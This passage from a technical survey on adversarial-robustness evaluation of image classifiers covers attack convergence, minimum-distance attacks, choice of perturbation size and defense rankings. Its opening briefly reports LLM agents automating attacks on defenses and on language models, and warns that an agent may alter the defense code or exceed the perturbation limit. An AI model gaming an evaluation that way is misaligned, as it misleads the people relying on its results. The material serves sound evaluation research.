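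Results improved within months. The later version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defenses, and that several agents together broke 37%, along with 87% of the course exercises. The claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated therefore no longer holds in general, though most published defenses survived these tests. The figures come from 2025 models and probably understate what current ones can do. *Claudini* (2026) also reports that agents, by repeatedly modifying and testing attacks on language models, produced white-box attacks that beat more than 30 existing methods. This requires a somewhat different skill, because the agents were improving a score and did not have to diagnose why a particular defense resists attack.

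In the first tests, an agent's attempt to break one defense cost between $0.51 and $3.74, so an evaluator can afford to try an agent on every new defense. The evaluator should run the images it returns through the original defense and check the size of each perturbation, since the agent may have altered the code or exceeded the perturbation limit. If the agent finds no successful attack, that is very weak evidence of robustness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never got 20 of the 51 defenses running in a usable form, for reasons unrelated to their robustness.

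## How many iterations are enough, and why mean distance needs the most

Even a well-chosen attack overstates robustness if it stops too early. An attack has *converged* when further iterations no longer improve its result. The number of iterations this takes depends on the model, the attack and what the evaluator wants to report. A run long enough to measure robust accuracy at one ε may be far too short to measure mean distance.

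### Testing a fixed-budget attack for convergence

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success rate against the number of iterations for at least a few inputs. If the curve is still rising at the end, the attack needs more iterations. The evaluator can then check the chosen number by doubling it and seeing whether the attack breaks any more inputs.

Both runs should use the same images, so that any difference between them is not due to sampling. If the attack shrinks its step size on a schedule, as Auto-PGD does, each point on the plot needs its own run. The first 100 iterations of a 1,000-iteration run take larger steps than a complete 100-iteration run, so taking every point from one long run would make the shorter attack look weaker than it is.

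As a rough starting point, the 2019 guidance says that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 iterations at ℓ∞ 8/255 with steps of 1/255. The number needed is usually proportional to ε and inversely proportional to the step size. With these settings, for example, PGD needs eight steps to get from the original image to the edge of the permitted region and 16 to cross the region.

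Black-box attacks often need far more, and over 100,000 queries is not unusual. The Boundary Attack uses only the model's top label, so it has to propose random moves and may need hundreds of thousands of updates, according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019).

Limiting the iterations is hard to justify as part of a threat model. As Carlini and colleagues point out, few realistic attackers could compute 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000.

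A level curve shows only that this particular attack has stopped improving. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) ran PGD on the CIFAR-10 defense whose reported accuracy of 31.4% AutoAttack reduced to zero. PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 90.2%, whether the step size was ε/10 or ε/2. The gradients had almost vanished, so doubling the iterations would probably have left accuracy unchanged, and the attack would have passed the convergence test.

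### The case that took a million steps

The guidance also mentions a case in which white-box gradient descent needed a million iterations. In that case, *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (Qian and Wegman, 2018) attacked several MNIST networks under ℓ2 at ε = 3, including an undefended network, the adversarially trained network from Madry and colleagues, and the paper's own "nonexpansive" network, whose output never changes by a greater distance than its input. The table shows the remaining accuracy as the iteration limit increased.

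| Iteration limit | Undefended | Adversarially trained | Nonexpansive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70.2% | 91.7% | 77.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 51.5% | 20.3% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 16.0% | 20.1% |
| 100,000 | 0% | 9.8% | 20.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 7.6% | 20.1% |

Stopping at 1,000 iterations would have ranked the adversarially trained network far above the nonexpansive one, but longer runs reverse that order. In one example, after 1,000 iterations the attack had found a perturbation of length 4.4 that made the network classify a 0 as a 5. After 10,000 iterations, it had found one of length 2.1 for the same image.

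The doubling test would have revealed most of this. Between 1,000 and 10,000 iterations, the adversarially trained network lost an average of about 11 points per doubling. Between 100,000 and a million, it lost about 0.7 points per doubling, which an evaluator could easily mistake for convergence.

Qian and Wegman concluded that adversarial training gives little real protection at this ε and mainly makes adversarial examples harder to find. They attributed their own network's stable result to a guarantee that no perturbation shorter than half the gap between the top two scores can change the label. The guarantee explains only part of the result, because it covers a perturbation of length 3 only when the gap is more than 6, and the average gap was 2.8.

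The case was extreme because the attack was poorly suited to the network. Madry and colleagues had trained the network against ℓ∞ perturbations, and its thresholding filters output zero for small changes to dark pixels. An ℓ2 attack therefore gets little useful gradient near the original image, where the attack used here starts. Carlini and Wagner introduced this minimum-distance attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016).

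The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) solved the same problem quickly. It started from an image of a different class and worked back towards the original, generally coming close to its final result within 10 to 20 queries. It did particularly well on adversarially trained networks such as this one. It found adversarial examples within a distance of 1.15 for half the images, so the network's true robust accuracy at ε = 3 is probably close to zero.

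Qian and Wegman's CIFAR-10 results are more typical. Under ℓ2 at ε = 1.5, the adversarially trained network kept 13.9% accuracy after 100 iterations, 9.4% after 1,000 and 9.0% after 10,000. Splitting the 10,000 iterations into ten separate runs of 1,000 lowered accuracy slightly further, to 8.7%.

### Why every overestimate enters the mean

Let d\* be the true minimum distance of an input and d the distance that an attack finds. An attack can only overestimate the distance, so d = d\* + e, where the error e is zero or positive. Averaging over n inputs gives

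$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^*+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

The distance an attack finds is never smaller than the distance to the closest adversarial example, so errors on different inputs can't cancel. The reported mean is too high by the average error, and it is correct only if the attack finds the closest adversarial example for every input.

Robust accuracy at a fixed ε is more forgiving. The evaluator counts an input as robust if d is greater than ε, and this is a mistake only when d\* ≤ ε < d. An error on any other input, however large, makes no difference. Here is an example with four inputs and an attack that stopped too early:

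| Input | True distance | Distance found | Values of ε at which the input is miscounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| C | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 to 1.3 |
| D | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 to 3.0 |
| Mean | 0.9 | 1.325 | |

The reported mean is 47% too high, but the robust accuracy at ε = 0.8 is correct, because inputs C and D survive according to both columns, which gives 50%. At ε = 0.6, the evaluator reports 75% instead of 50%, because the attack has not found the adversarial example for B at distance 0.5.

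The area under the robustness curve R(ε) is the mean distance, because each input adds 1/n to the curve's height until ε reaches that input's distance, and so contributes a strip of height 1/n and length dᵢ:

$$\int_0^\infty R(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i$$

The error in the mean is thus the area between the measured curve and the true one. In the example, the measured curve is 25 percentage points too high over the four ranges in the last column. Their lengths add up to 1.7, so the error is 0.25 × 1.7 = 0.425, the difference between 1.325 and 0.9. The mean includes the gap between the curves at every ε, whereas a test at one ε includes only the gap at that ε.

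The mean also gives the most weight to the inputs that are hardest to attack. Input D accounts for 59% of the total error, although it is so robust that most evaluators would never test an ε large enough to affect its result.

Real attacks show the same contrast. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) ran two minimum-distance attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. One attack's mean distance was 6% higher than the other's, but accuracy at ε = 0.5 was almost the same (0.1% and 0.2%) because nearly every image had an adversarial example much closer than 0.5.

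The error can still affect accuracy at a fixed ε. On an undefended MNIST network, the mean distances found by the same two attacks differed by only 2%, but the network's accuracies at ε = 1.5 were 42.1% and 45.2%. That ε is close to the typical minimum distance, so slightly longer perturbations put many images over the limit.

### Searching for the smallest perturbation

Mean distance also needs more iterations because the search is harder. As Rony and colleagues explain, a fixed-budget attack can easily enforce its constraint by projecting the perturbation back whenever it grows longer than ε. A minimum-distance attack has to shorten the perturbation while keeping the input misclassified, and no simple projection does that.

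A fixed-budget attack can stop as soon as an image's label changes, but a minimum-distance attack has to keep searching for a smaller perturbation. If it succeeds at a distance of 0.7, it may still succeed at 0.5.

Carlini and Wagner's attack combines the two aims in one quantity and minimizes it by gradient descent:

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot g(x+\delta)$$

Here δ is the perturbation and g measures how far the model is from making the desired error. For a targeted attack, g is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, or zero once the target is ahead. The penalty weight c sets how much g counts relative to the length of δ.

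The linear classifier from the first section shows what c does. Its score is 5 at the input and falls by 5 for each unit moved directly towards the boundary, which is at distance 1. After a move of length u, the attack's objective is u² + c(5 − 5u), which is smallest at u = 2.5c. With c = 0.2, the attack stops at 0.5, halfway to the boundary, so the label does not change. The attack reaches the boundary only if c is at least 0.4.

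A very large c causes a different problem in a deep network. The first steps follow whichever direction reduces g fastest and ignore the perturbation's length, so the attack can end at an adversarial example that is farther away than necessary. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest c that succeeds usually works best, and they look for it by binary search, rerunning the whole attack for each value.

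The best value of c varies widely between images. Rony and colleagues found best values from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ on MNIST, a factor of about 65,000, and adversarially trained networks often needed higher ones. When Carlini and Wagner compared versions of their attack, they tried 20 values of c for each image with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 steps in all. Most of these steps were a precaution, since they reported that 1,000 steps were enough to get to 95% of the optimum in 92% of cases.

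### Four faster attacks

**DDN.** Rony and colleagues removed the penalty weight. Their attack, *decoupled direction and norm* (DDN), keeps a current length, which starts at 1, and handles direction and length separately:

1. Take a gradient step that makes the error more likely.
2. If the previous point fooled the model, reduce the length by 5%. Otherwise, increase it by 5%.
3. Rescale the perturbation to exactly this length, and repeat.

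Near the boundary, the perturbation's length alternately increases and decreases by 5%. Each pair of steps multiplies it by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so it still shrinks by 0.25% per pair. The 5% setting also lets the attack reduce the length from 1 to 0.006 in 100 steps, and 0.006 is about the smallest change that survives rounding to whole pixel values.

The table compares the mean ℓ2 distances for DDN and Carlini and Wagner's attack on undefended networks. Carlini and Wagner's attack used nine values of c, with up to 10,000 steps for each.

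| Dataset | Carlini-Wagner: average gradients computed | Carlini-Wagner: distance | DDN, 100 steps | DDN, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 54,007 | 1.396 | 1.456 | 1.424 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36,009 | 0.154 | 0.150 | 0.148 |
| ImageNet | 21,309 | 0.469 | 0.383 | 0.362 |

On ImageNet, 100 steps of DDN took under ten minutes for 1,000 images, while the older attack took over 35 hours and found longer perturbations. (The 100-step mean leaves out the 0.4% of images on which DDN failed.) An attack can seem to have converged even when shorter perturbations exist. On MNIST, DDN's mean fell by less than 1% between 300 and 1,000 steps, but it was still 2% above the mean from Carlini and Wagner's attack. Taking the shortest perturbation that any of three attacks found for each image gave a mean of 1.378, lower than either attack's mean.

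Croce and Hein's FAB improves on DeepFool, which moves to a flat approximation of the decision boundary and stops at the first misclassified point. Nothing in DeepFool keeps that point near the original image. FAB finds the points on the approximate boundary nearest to the current point and to the original image, then moves to a weighted average of the two. When it crosses the actual decision boundary, it moves a tenth of the way back to the original image and continues from there. Each iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

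FAB has no step size to tune, and multiplying the logits by a constant doesn't affect it. On the defense where accuracy under PGD stayed at 90.2%, FAB reduced it to 0.3% without any adjustment.

A minimum-distance attack also gives the whole robustness curve from one run, because the evaluator can sort the distances and read off the accuracy at any ε. PGD normally needs a separate run for each ε. In Croce and Hein's experiments with five values of ε and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, PGD took 31,900 seconds under ℓ2 or ℓ∞, and FAB took 12,093 seconds with the same number of restarts. The gap would be smaller if PGD skipped images it had already broken at a lower ε.

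FAB did not always find more errors than PGD within a given ε. On a reduced version of ImageNet, average accuracy under ℓ2 attacks was 31.75% with PGD and 33.24% with FAB. An evaluator who reports robust accuracy at one ε should therefore also run a fixed-budget attack such as PGD at that ε.

The Brendel-Bethge attack starts from an image of another class. It first runs a binary search of up to ten steps along the line between that image and the original to reach the decision boundary. It then moves along the boundary towards the original. At each step, it uses the gradient to estimate which way the boundary runs, then solves a small optimization problem to find the point closest to the original that stays on the boundary, has valid pixel values and lies within a set distance of the current point.

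Brendel and colleagues argue that gradients are most reliable near the boundary, which would explain why the attack succeeds on networks that mask gradients around the original image. The attack is also easy to set up. Making its one setting 100 times too large or too small changed the result by less than 15%, while a tenfold error in the learning rate worsened Carlini and Wagner's attack by almost 50%.

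DDN works only under ℓ2. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor et al., 2021) extends the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ with the *fast minimum-norm* (FMN) attack. FMN alternates between adjusting a limit on the perturbation's size and taking a gradient step within that limit. Until it finds an adversarial example, it sets the limit by estimating the distance to the decision boundary as if the classifier were linear. After that, it lowers the limit by a percentage when the current point fools the model and raises it when it doesn't. The percentage shrinks over the run so that the swings around the boundary die out. Unlike DDN, FMN lets the perturbation be smaller than the limit, which matters for norms such as ℓ0 and ℓ1.

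FMN often converged within 10 to 30 queries and rarely needed more than 100. Its settings still affect the result, and a later version, *HO-FMN* (2024), tunes them automatically.

### One network, five attacks

The adversarially trained MNIST network shows how much the choice of attack can matter. Three groups measured its median minimum distance under ℓ2, each on 1,000 images. Rony and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's attack for up to 90,000 steps and DDN for 1,000. The other two used about 1,000 steps per run but kept the best of several runs for each image.

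| Attack | Rony and colleagues | Brendel and colleagues | Pintor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 2.11 | 3.24 | 4.22 |
| DDN | 1.90 | 1.59 | 1.71 |
| FAB | | | 1.36 |
| Brendel-Bethge | | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| FMN | | | 1.23 |

Even with 90,000 steps, Carlini and Wagner's attack gave a distance more than 80% above the lowest figure in the table. A better attack with a hundredth of the steps came much closer to that figure. The true median may be even lower because every entry is an upper bound.

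The figure of 1,000 queries for the newer attacks covers only one run. Pintor and colleagues ran each attack 10 to 16 times per image, with different settings or starting points, so they used over 10,000 queries per image. When they used the same settings for every image, FMN's median on this network rose from 1.23 to 1.42 and the Brendel-Bethge attack's rose from 1.34 to 1.82.

### Mean, median and failed attacks

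If a minimum-distance attack finds no adversarial example for an image, that image has no measured distance. A single such failure makes the mean distance infinite or undefined, and how researchers handle it can greatly change the result.

Leaving failed attacks out of the mean is the riskiest way to handle them. Carlini and Wagner compared versions of their attack on the hardest target class for each image, and averaged only over successes. One version succeeded on 18% of images with a mean distance of 2.93, and another succeeded on all of them with a mean distance of 6.03. The first looks twice as strong by mean distance because it broke only the easy images. With failures left out, the mean is no longer an upper bound on the true mean distance, and a fragile attack can make a model look either stronger or weaker than it is.

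Brendel et al., Pintor et al. and Schott et al. avoid this problem by reporting the median. If the attack on input D in the earlier example had failed, the mean would be infinite, but the median would still be 1.0, halfway between 0.7 and 1.3.

The median still depends on how good the attack is. In that example the true median is 0.7, so the reported median is 43% too high, an error almost as large as the mean's. The median is the ε at which the robustness curve crosses 50%, so only errors near that point affect it, but they affect it in full.

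The median also leaves out the more robust half of the images. Cinà and colleagues object that neither the median nor the success rate at one ε shows whether the attack succeeds at larger perturbations, which would help to reveal a faulty attack. Mean and median can also rank two attacks differently. On ImageNet, DeepFool had a lower median distance than 1,000 steps of DDN (0.266 against 0.319) but a higher mean (0.380 against 0.362), even though the mean left out DeepFool's failures. DeepFool evidently did well on typical images and badly on a minority. Rony and colleagues rounded DDN's images to valid pixel values, which may also have affected the comparison.

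A mean with a stated cap is often a good compromise. The evaluator chooses the largest distance of interest and counts every longer distance, and every failed attack, as that value. The capped mean equals the area under the robustness curve up to the cap. With a cap of 1, the true distances in the example become 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, with a mean of 0.65. The distances found by the attack become 0.3, 0.7, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.75. The error falls from 47% to 15% because input D no longer contributes to it. The cap has to be the same for every model in a comparison, and the report should give the number of images that reached it.

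### How many steps to run now

With newer attacks, most white-box tests no longer need tens of thousands of steps. Pintor and colleagues compared five ℓ2 attacks on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Madry and colleagues. After 1,000 queries, the attacks had reached results within about 10% of one another. Four of the five had come within 10% of their own final result in fewer than 30 queries, so running 90,000 steps on such a network would gain very little.

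Checking for convergence is as important as before because some models are still hard to attack. Pintor and colleagues also attacked an MNIST network trained for certified robustness. Under ℓ2, Carlini and Wagner's attack gave no usable median, and the other attacks found median perturbation sizes of 2.97 (FAB), 1.61 (Brendel-Bethge), 0.94 (FMN) and 0.79 (DDN). FMN converged fastest, after 190 queries, while DDN took 474 but found smaller perturbations. The gap between attacks was far wider under ℓ1, where the median was 109.4 for FAB and 1.96 for FMN. They suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images caused the difficulty.

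Extra time is usually better spent varying the search than adding steps to the same attack, although, as Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) observe in *Walking on the Edge*, iterative methods can in principle always find better solutions with more time. In Qian and Wegman's CIFAR-10 test, ten short runs slightly beat one long run. Combining attacks image by image beat each individual attack that Rony and colleagues tried. Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten random starting points work well, and that random starts can shorten perturbations by about 10%.

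For robust accuracy at one ε, an evaluator can start with 100 iterations, or 1,000 on ImageNet, and double until accuracy stops falling. For mean distance, a reasonable start is to run two minimum-distance attacks that search differently, such as FMN and the Brendel-Bethge attack, for 1,000 steps each from several starting points, and keep the shortest perturbation for each image. The evaluator should then double the steps and check how much the mean falls. If the aim is to show that one defense has a 5% larger mean distance than another, a mean that still falls by 3% with each doubling is too imprecise.

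All the faster attacks here need gradients, so they don't shorten a black-box test. An attack that uses only the model's labels may still need 100,000 or more queries per image.

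## Choosing the range of perturbation sizes

Even a converged attack measures robust accuracy only at the ε where it ran. Most papers pick one ε for each norm, and the same values recur:

| Dataset | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | | |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 3.0 | 40 |

The ℓ∞ values for MNIST and CIFAR-10 became standard after Madry and colleagues trained and tested networks at those sizes in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wanted the permitted changes to capture what people perceive as similar images, and noted that others had recently studied ℓ∞ for this purpose. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the leaderboard, adopted 8/255 and 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Earlier researchers had chosen these limits so that the true label should stay the same after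 any permitted change. Scionis and colleagues use the remaining values in the table as reference points for AutoAttack.

These conventions can change. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu et al., 2019) tested three ImageNet defenses designed for perturbations of up to 16/255, four times today's usual limit.

### What one value leaves untested

Accuracy can fall sharply just past the conventional ε. *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics* (2018) reports that the MNIST network from Madry and colleagues had 93.71% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.3 and 0.02% at ε = 0.4.

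Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, tried to fix this by retraining the network at larger limits. Training worked at ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with accuracy under attack of 95.53%, 92.65% and 91.14%. At 0.4, accuracy fell to 11.35%, even on clean images. That is the share of 1s in the MNIST test set, so the network was evidently giving every image the same label. Sharma and Chen found this understandable because perturbations of that size are plainly visible. But another MNIST defense is proven to keep at least 87% accuracy at 0.4, so the training method caused the failure. Testing only at 0.3 stops near the largest ε this method could handle.

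Smaller values matter too, because people often notice larger perturbations. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether photographs of birds contained a perturbation. Each person saw ten photographs in five versions: one unaltered and four attacked at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People nearly always missed the smallest perturbations but spotted most of those at 4/255 and over 80% of those at 8/255.

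Redgrave and Czajka conclude that small perturbations pose the greater risk, because a human operator could notice the large ones. The participants had seen examples and were looking for alterations, so a casual viewer would probably miss more of them. The argument also doesn't apply when nobody looks at the images, as in an automatic upload filter.

### How far the curve should run

The range should start at zero, pass through the ε that the defense claims, and continue until robust accuracy reaches zero. The part beyond the claimed ε shows whether protection fades gradually or collapses, as it did between 0.3 and 0.4 on MNIST. Carlini and colleagues want the curve to reach zero because an attacker with no limit could simply replace the image with one from another class. A curve that levels off higher usually points to a faulty attack. (The exception is a model that gives every input the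 same label, which stays at 10% on a balanced ten-class dataset whatever the attacker does.)

An evaluator can get the whole curve from a fixed-budget attack by running a binary search on ε for each image. If the range goes up to 64/255, the first run uses 32/255, and the second uses 16/255 if the first succeeded or 48/255 if it failed. Six runs locate the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds to within 1/255.

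An evaluator can also run the attack on all images at a few well-chosen sizes. Scionis and colleagues drew AutoAttack's curve by running it at ten values of ε and joining the results with straight lines. The values were the conventional ε and nine percentiles of the minimum distances that other attacks had found for the same model. Percentiles put the test points where the curve is falling, whereas evenly spaced values can put most of them on a flat stretch.

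### Sizes that no classifier can withstand

Some values of ε are too large for any classifier to be robust. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5 can move every value to 0.5 and turn any image solid gray. The classifier then gives every image the same label, which is right for at most 10% of them on CIFAR-10. A higher reported accuracy at this ε means that the attack failed. The same argument gives a limit in ℓ2, because no CIFAR-10 image is farther than 27.7 (0.5 × √3,072) from solid gray, and no MNIST image is farther than 14.

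The data impose a tighter limit. Carlini and colleagues point out that the median ℓ2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so a median minimum adversarial distance above 9 is not feasible. The limit is even lower for robustness on both images in a pair. If two images with different labels are 9 apart, their midpoint is 4.5 from each. A classifier can give that point only one label, so it can't be robust on both images at ε = 4.5.

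Images become unreadable to people at ℓ∞ perturbations well below 0.5. According to Carlini and colleagues, noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images completely unrecognizable, although people can often still read MNIST digits at 0.3.

### When the attack changes the true label

An attack can also leave an image readable but showing something else. A model that keeps its original prediction is then wrong, but a robustness test counts it as right. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call such an input an *invariance-based adversarial example*. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, and a robust model still classifies it as a 3.

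They made these examples without using any model. For each of 100 random MNIST test images, a program looked for the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the original to look more like it, within the limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on a new label.

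| Limit | Label changed, by program | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels on average | 55% | |

Even the conventional MNIST limit of ε = 0.3 is therefore too large for a fair number of digits. A classifier that always agreed with people would change its answer on at least 21 of the 100 images, so it would score at most 79% on a standard test at this limit. The network from Madry and colleagues scores 88.50% under AutoAttack at the same ε. With 100 images, the 79% could be off by about eight points either way, so the network's higher score is only suggestive evidence that it agrees with people less than its accuracy implies.

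At ε = 0.4, the defense with 87% certified accuracy kept the original label on 96% of the images altered by the program, but agreed with people on only 63% of them. On the images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the model's prediction will stay the same at an ε where the right answer often changes.

Models with more conventional robustness did worse on this test. On the images perturbed at 0.4 that people now labeled differently, an undefended network gave the new label 51% of the time. The network from Madry and colleagues did so 16% of the time, though they never claimed robustness at 0.4. A version of the defense from Schott and colleagues that rounds pixels to black or white did so 8% of the time. When Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against increasingly large perturbations, the networks agreed with people less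 as the limit rose. Even networks robust only to perturbations below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one, so choosing a small ε reduces the problem but does not remove it.

Networks can learn this false robustness because MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white. The training data contain few of the in-between shapes that would force a network to distinguish a slightly altered 3 from a 5. Training on rotated and shifted digits brought the networks closer to human judgment, but the ones trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network.

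Choosing ε is difficult because a norm measures how much an image changes, not what the change means. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, which changed the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19. Random noise with the same ℓ2 norm is invisible, so any ε large enough to allow all such noise also allows the pineapple.

They also cite signs of the same problem on photographs. Perturbations of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a perturbation of 16/255, the limit the 2019 defenses aimed at, can make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class.

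### How well people do at 8/255

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) checked whether the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit is small enough. They used their own network, which tops the RobustBench list with 73.71% robust accuracy. AutoAttack fooled it on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images.

Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled these attacked images and marked each answer as high or low confidence. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions. On average, their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images. If the people and GPT-4 had labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, the people's average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would have been 90.46% and GPT-4's would have been 85.31%.

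Bartoldson and colleagues then classed an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. They found 727 invalid images. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a recognizable object of the wrong class. The rest showed no clear object. Excluding the 727 images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the people's to 96.46%.

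The 90% ceiling is a rough estimate based on three people from one research team. The published figures imply that they also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions, so about a third of the ten-point shortfall would exist without any attack. But AutoAttack's perturbations were optimised to fool the network, and an attack aimed at people would presumably have lowered their score further. The estimate has some support from a separate extrapolation in the same paper, based on many training runs, in which robust accuracy levels off near 90% however much computing power researchers use.

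The corrected scores are less useful for comparing networks. Every removed image is one this network misclassified, so removal can only raise its score, and an attack on a different network would spoil different images. Uncorrected scores at 8/255 are still useful for comparison because the best CIFAR-10 networks remain well below 90%. A claimed score of 95% would be a reason to suspect that the attack is too weak or that the model doesn't respond to real changes in the image.

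An evaluator who wants to use an unfamiliar ε can run a small version of this study by asking people to label attacked images without seeing the originals. The images should come from an attack on a robust network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work that found such images fool people more often than images from attacks on undefended networks. A study that used an undefended network could therefore wrongly suggest that the ε is safe.

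### Curves that cross

If one defense were better than another at every ε, any ε would rank them correctly. Often the curves cross. Redgrave and Czajka compared ordinary adversarial training with their own variant, which leaves the most informative parts of each image unaltered during training. These are the results for one network design on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, averaged over five training runs:

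| ε | Ordinary adversarial training | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.85% | 86.07% |
| 1/255 | 80.07% | 81.26% |
| 2/255 | 75.96% | 75.73% |
| 4/255 | 66.31% | 63.04% |
| 8/255 | 45.52% | 36.50% |

The variant does better than ordinary training on clean images and against the smallest perturbations. The two are level at 2/255, and ordinary training leads by nine points at 8/255. A benchmark run only at 8/255 would rank the variant as worse, though it may be the better choice for someone who expects few attacks, all of them subtle.

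Some crossings deserve less attention. Dong and colleagues found that TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean and robust accuracy, beat PGD training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.05 but lost to it at 0.15. They took this as a reason to report curves. However, 0.15 is about 38/255, well past the size that can fool people, so the reversal is weak evidence of which network is better.

### A ranking over the whole curve

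In a July 2026 study, Scionis and colleagues measured how often rankings depend on ε. They tested 30 defenses, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, under all four norms, with 1,000 images per test.

To get the curves, they assembled sets of minimum-distance attacks from a pool of seven, including FMN, DDN and a new minimum-distance version of Auto-PGD. Each attack could run untargeted or aim at any of nine wrong classes, and most could also restart from five random points. A run could use up to 1,000 queries. For each norm, they built the set as follows:

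1. Start with no attacks.
2. For every possible addition, whether a new run or more queries for an existing one, calculate how much it would raise the set's average optimality (the AttackBench score) per extra query.
3. Make the best addition, and repeat until the set uses 4,000 queries per image. Continue to 8,000 and then 12,000.

An evaluator can therefore start with the smallest set and extend the same run later. Scionis and colleagues built the sets using 17 of the defenses and tested them on the other 13. Average optimality differed by less than 0.4 points between the two groups of defenses, so the sets were not tailored to the defenses used to build them.

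They then ranked the defenses without choosing an ε. For each image, they took the largest minimum distance that any of the defenses achieved. These distances define an imaginary best defense, whose curve they call the defense frontier. The *defense optimality index* is

$$\text{DOI}=\frac{\text{area under the defense's robustness curve}}{\text{area under the defense frontier}}$$

A defense that was the most robust on every image would score 100%. Since the area under a robustness curve is the mean distance, the index is a defense's mean distance divided by the frontier's. The frontier is the same for every defense on a given dataset and norm, so the index ranks defenses in the same order as mean distance.

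Like the mean, it can also be skewed by one very robust image. Suppose the minimum distances on three images are 1, 1 and 7 for defense A, and 2, 3 and 1 for defense B. The frontier's distances are 2, 3 and 7, which total 12. A scores 9/12, or 75%, and B scores 6/12, or 50%, but at ε = 1.5, A gets only one image right and B gets two.

### How much the rankings moved

When Scionis and colleagues ranked the defenses with AutoAttack at ten perturbation sizes, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defenses moved by at least five places under ℓ2. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet defenses moved by at least two.

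Changes in rank can exaggerate the difference, because many defenses have similar scores. Eleven of the CIFAR-10 defenses have an ℓ2 index between 54% and 61%, so a few points can move a defense past several others. But some of the reversals are large. At the conventional ℓ2 limit of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 defense trained against ℓ∞ has 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, and another trained against three norms at once has 58.9%. The second is more accurate at larger perturbation sizes and has a slightly higher index, 60.4% compared with 59.5%.

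Under ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair of defenses that changed order beyond the conventional ε. In that pair, on ImageNet, one defense leads the other by 53.9% to 45.2% at 4/255 but falls behind at larger ε, and their indices are almost equal (75.0% and 74.1%). Most of the other ℓ∞ changes presumably happened below the conventional ε, which is another reason to report results at small ε.

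### The new attack sets against AutoAttack

The table compares the 12,000-query sets with AutoAttack on the 13 defenses not used to build them. A lead means lower measured robust accuracy.

| Norm | Sets at least as good over the whole curve | Sets at least as good at the conventional ε | Average lead at the conventional ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points |
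| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | AutoAttack ahead by 0.2 points |

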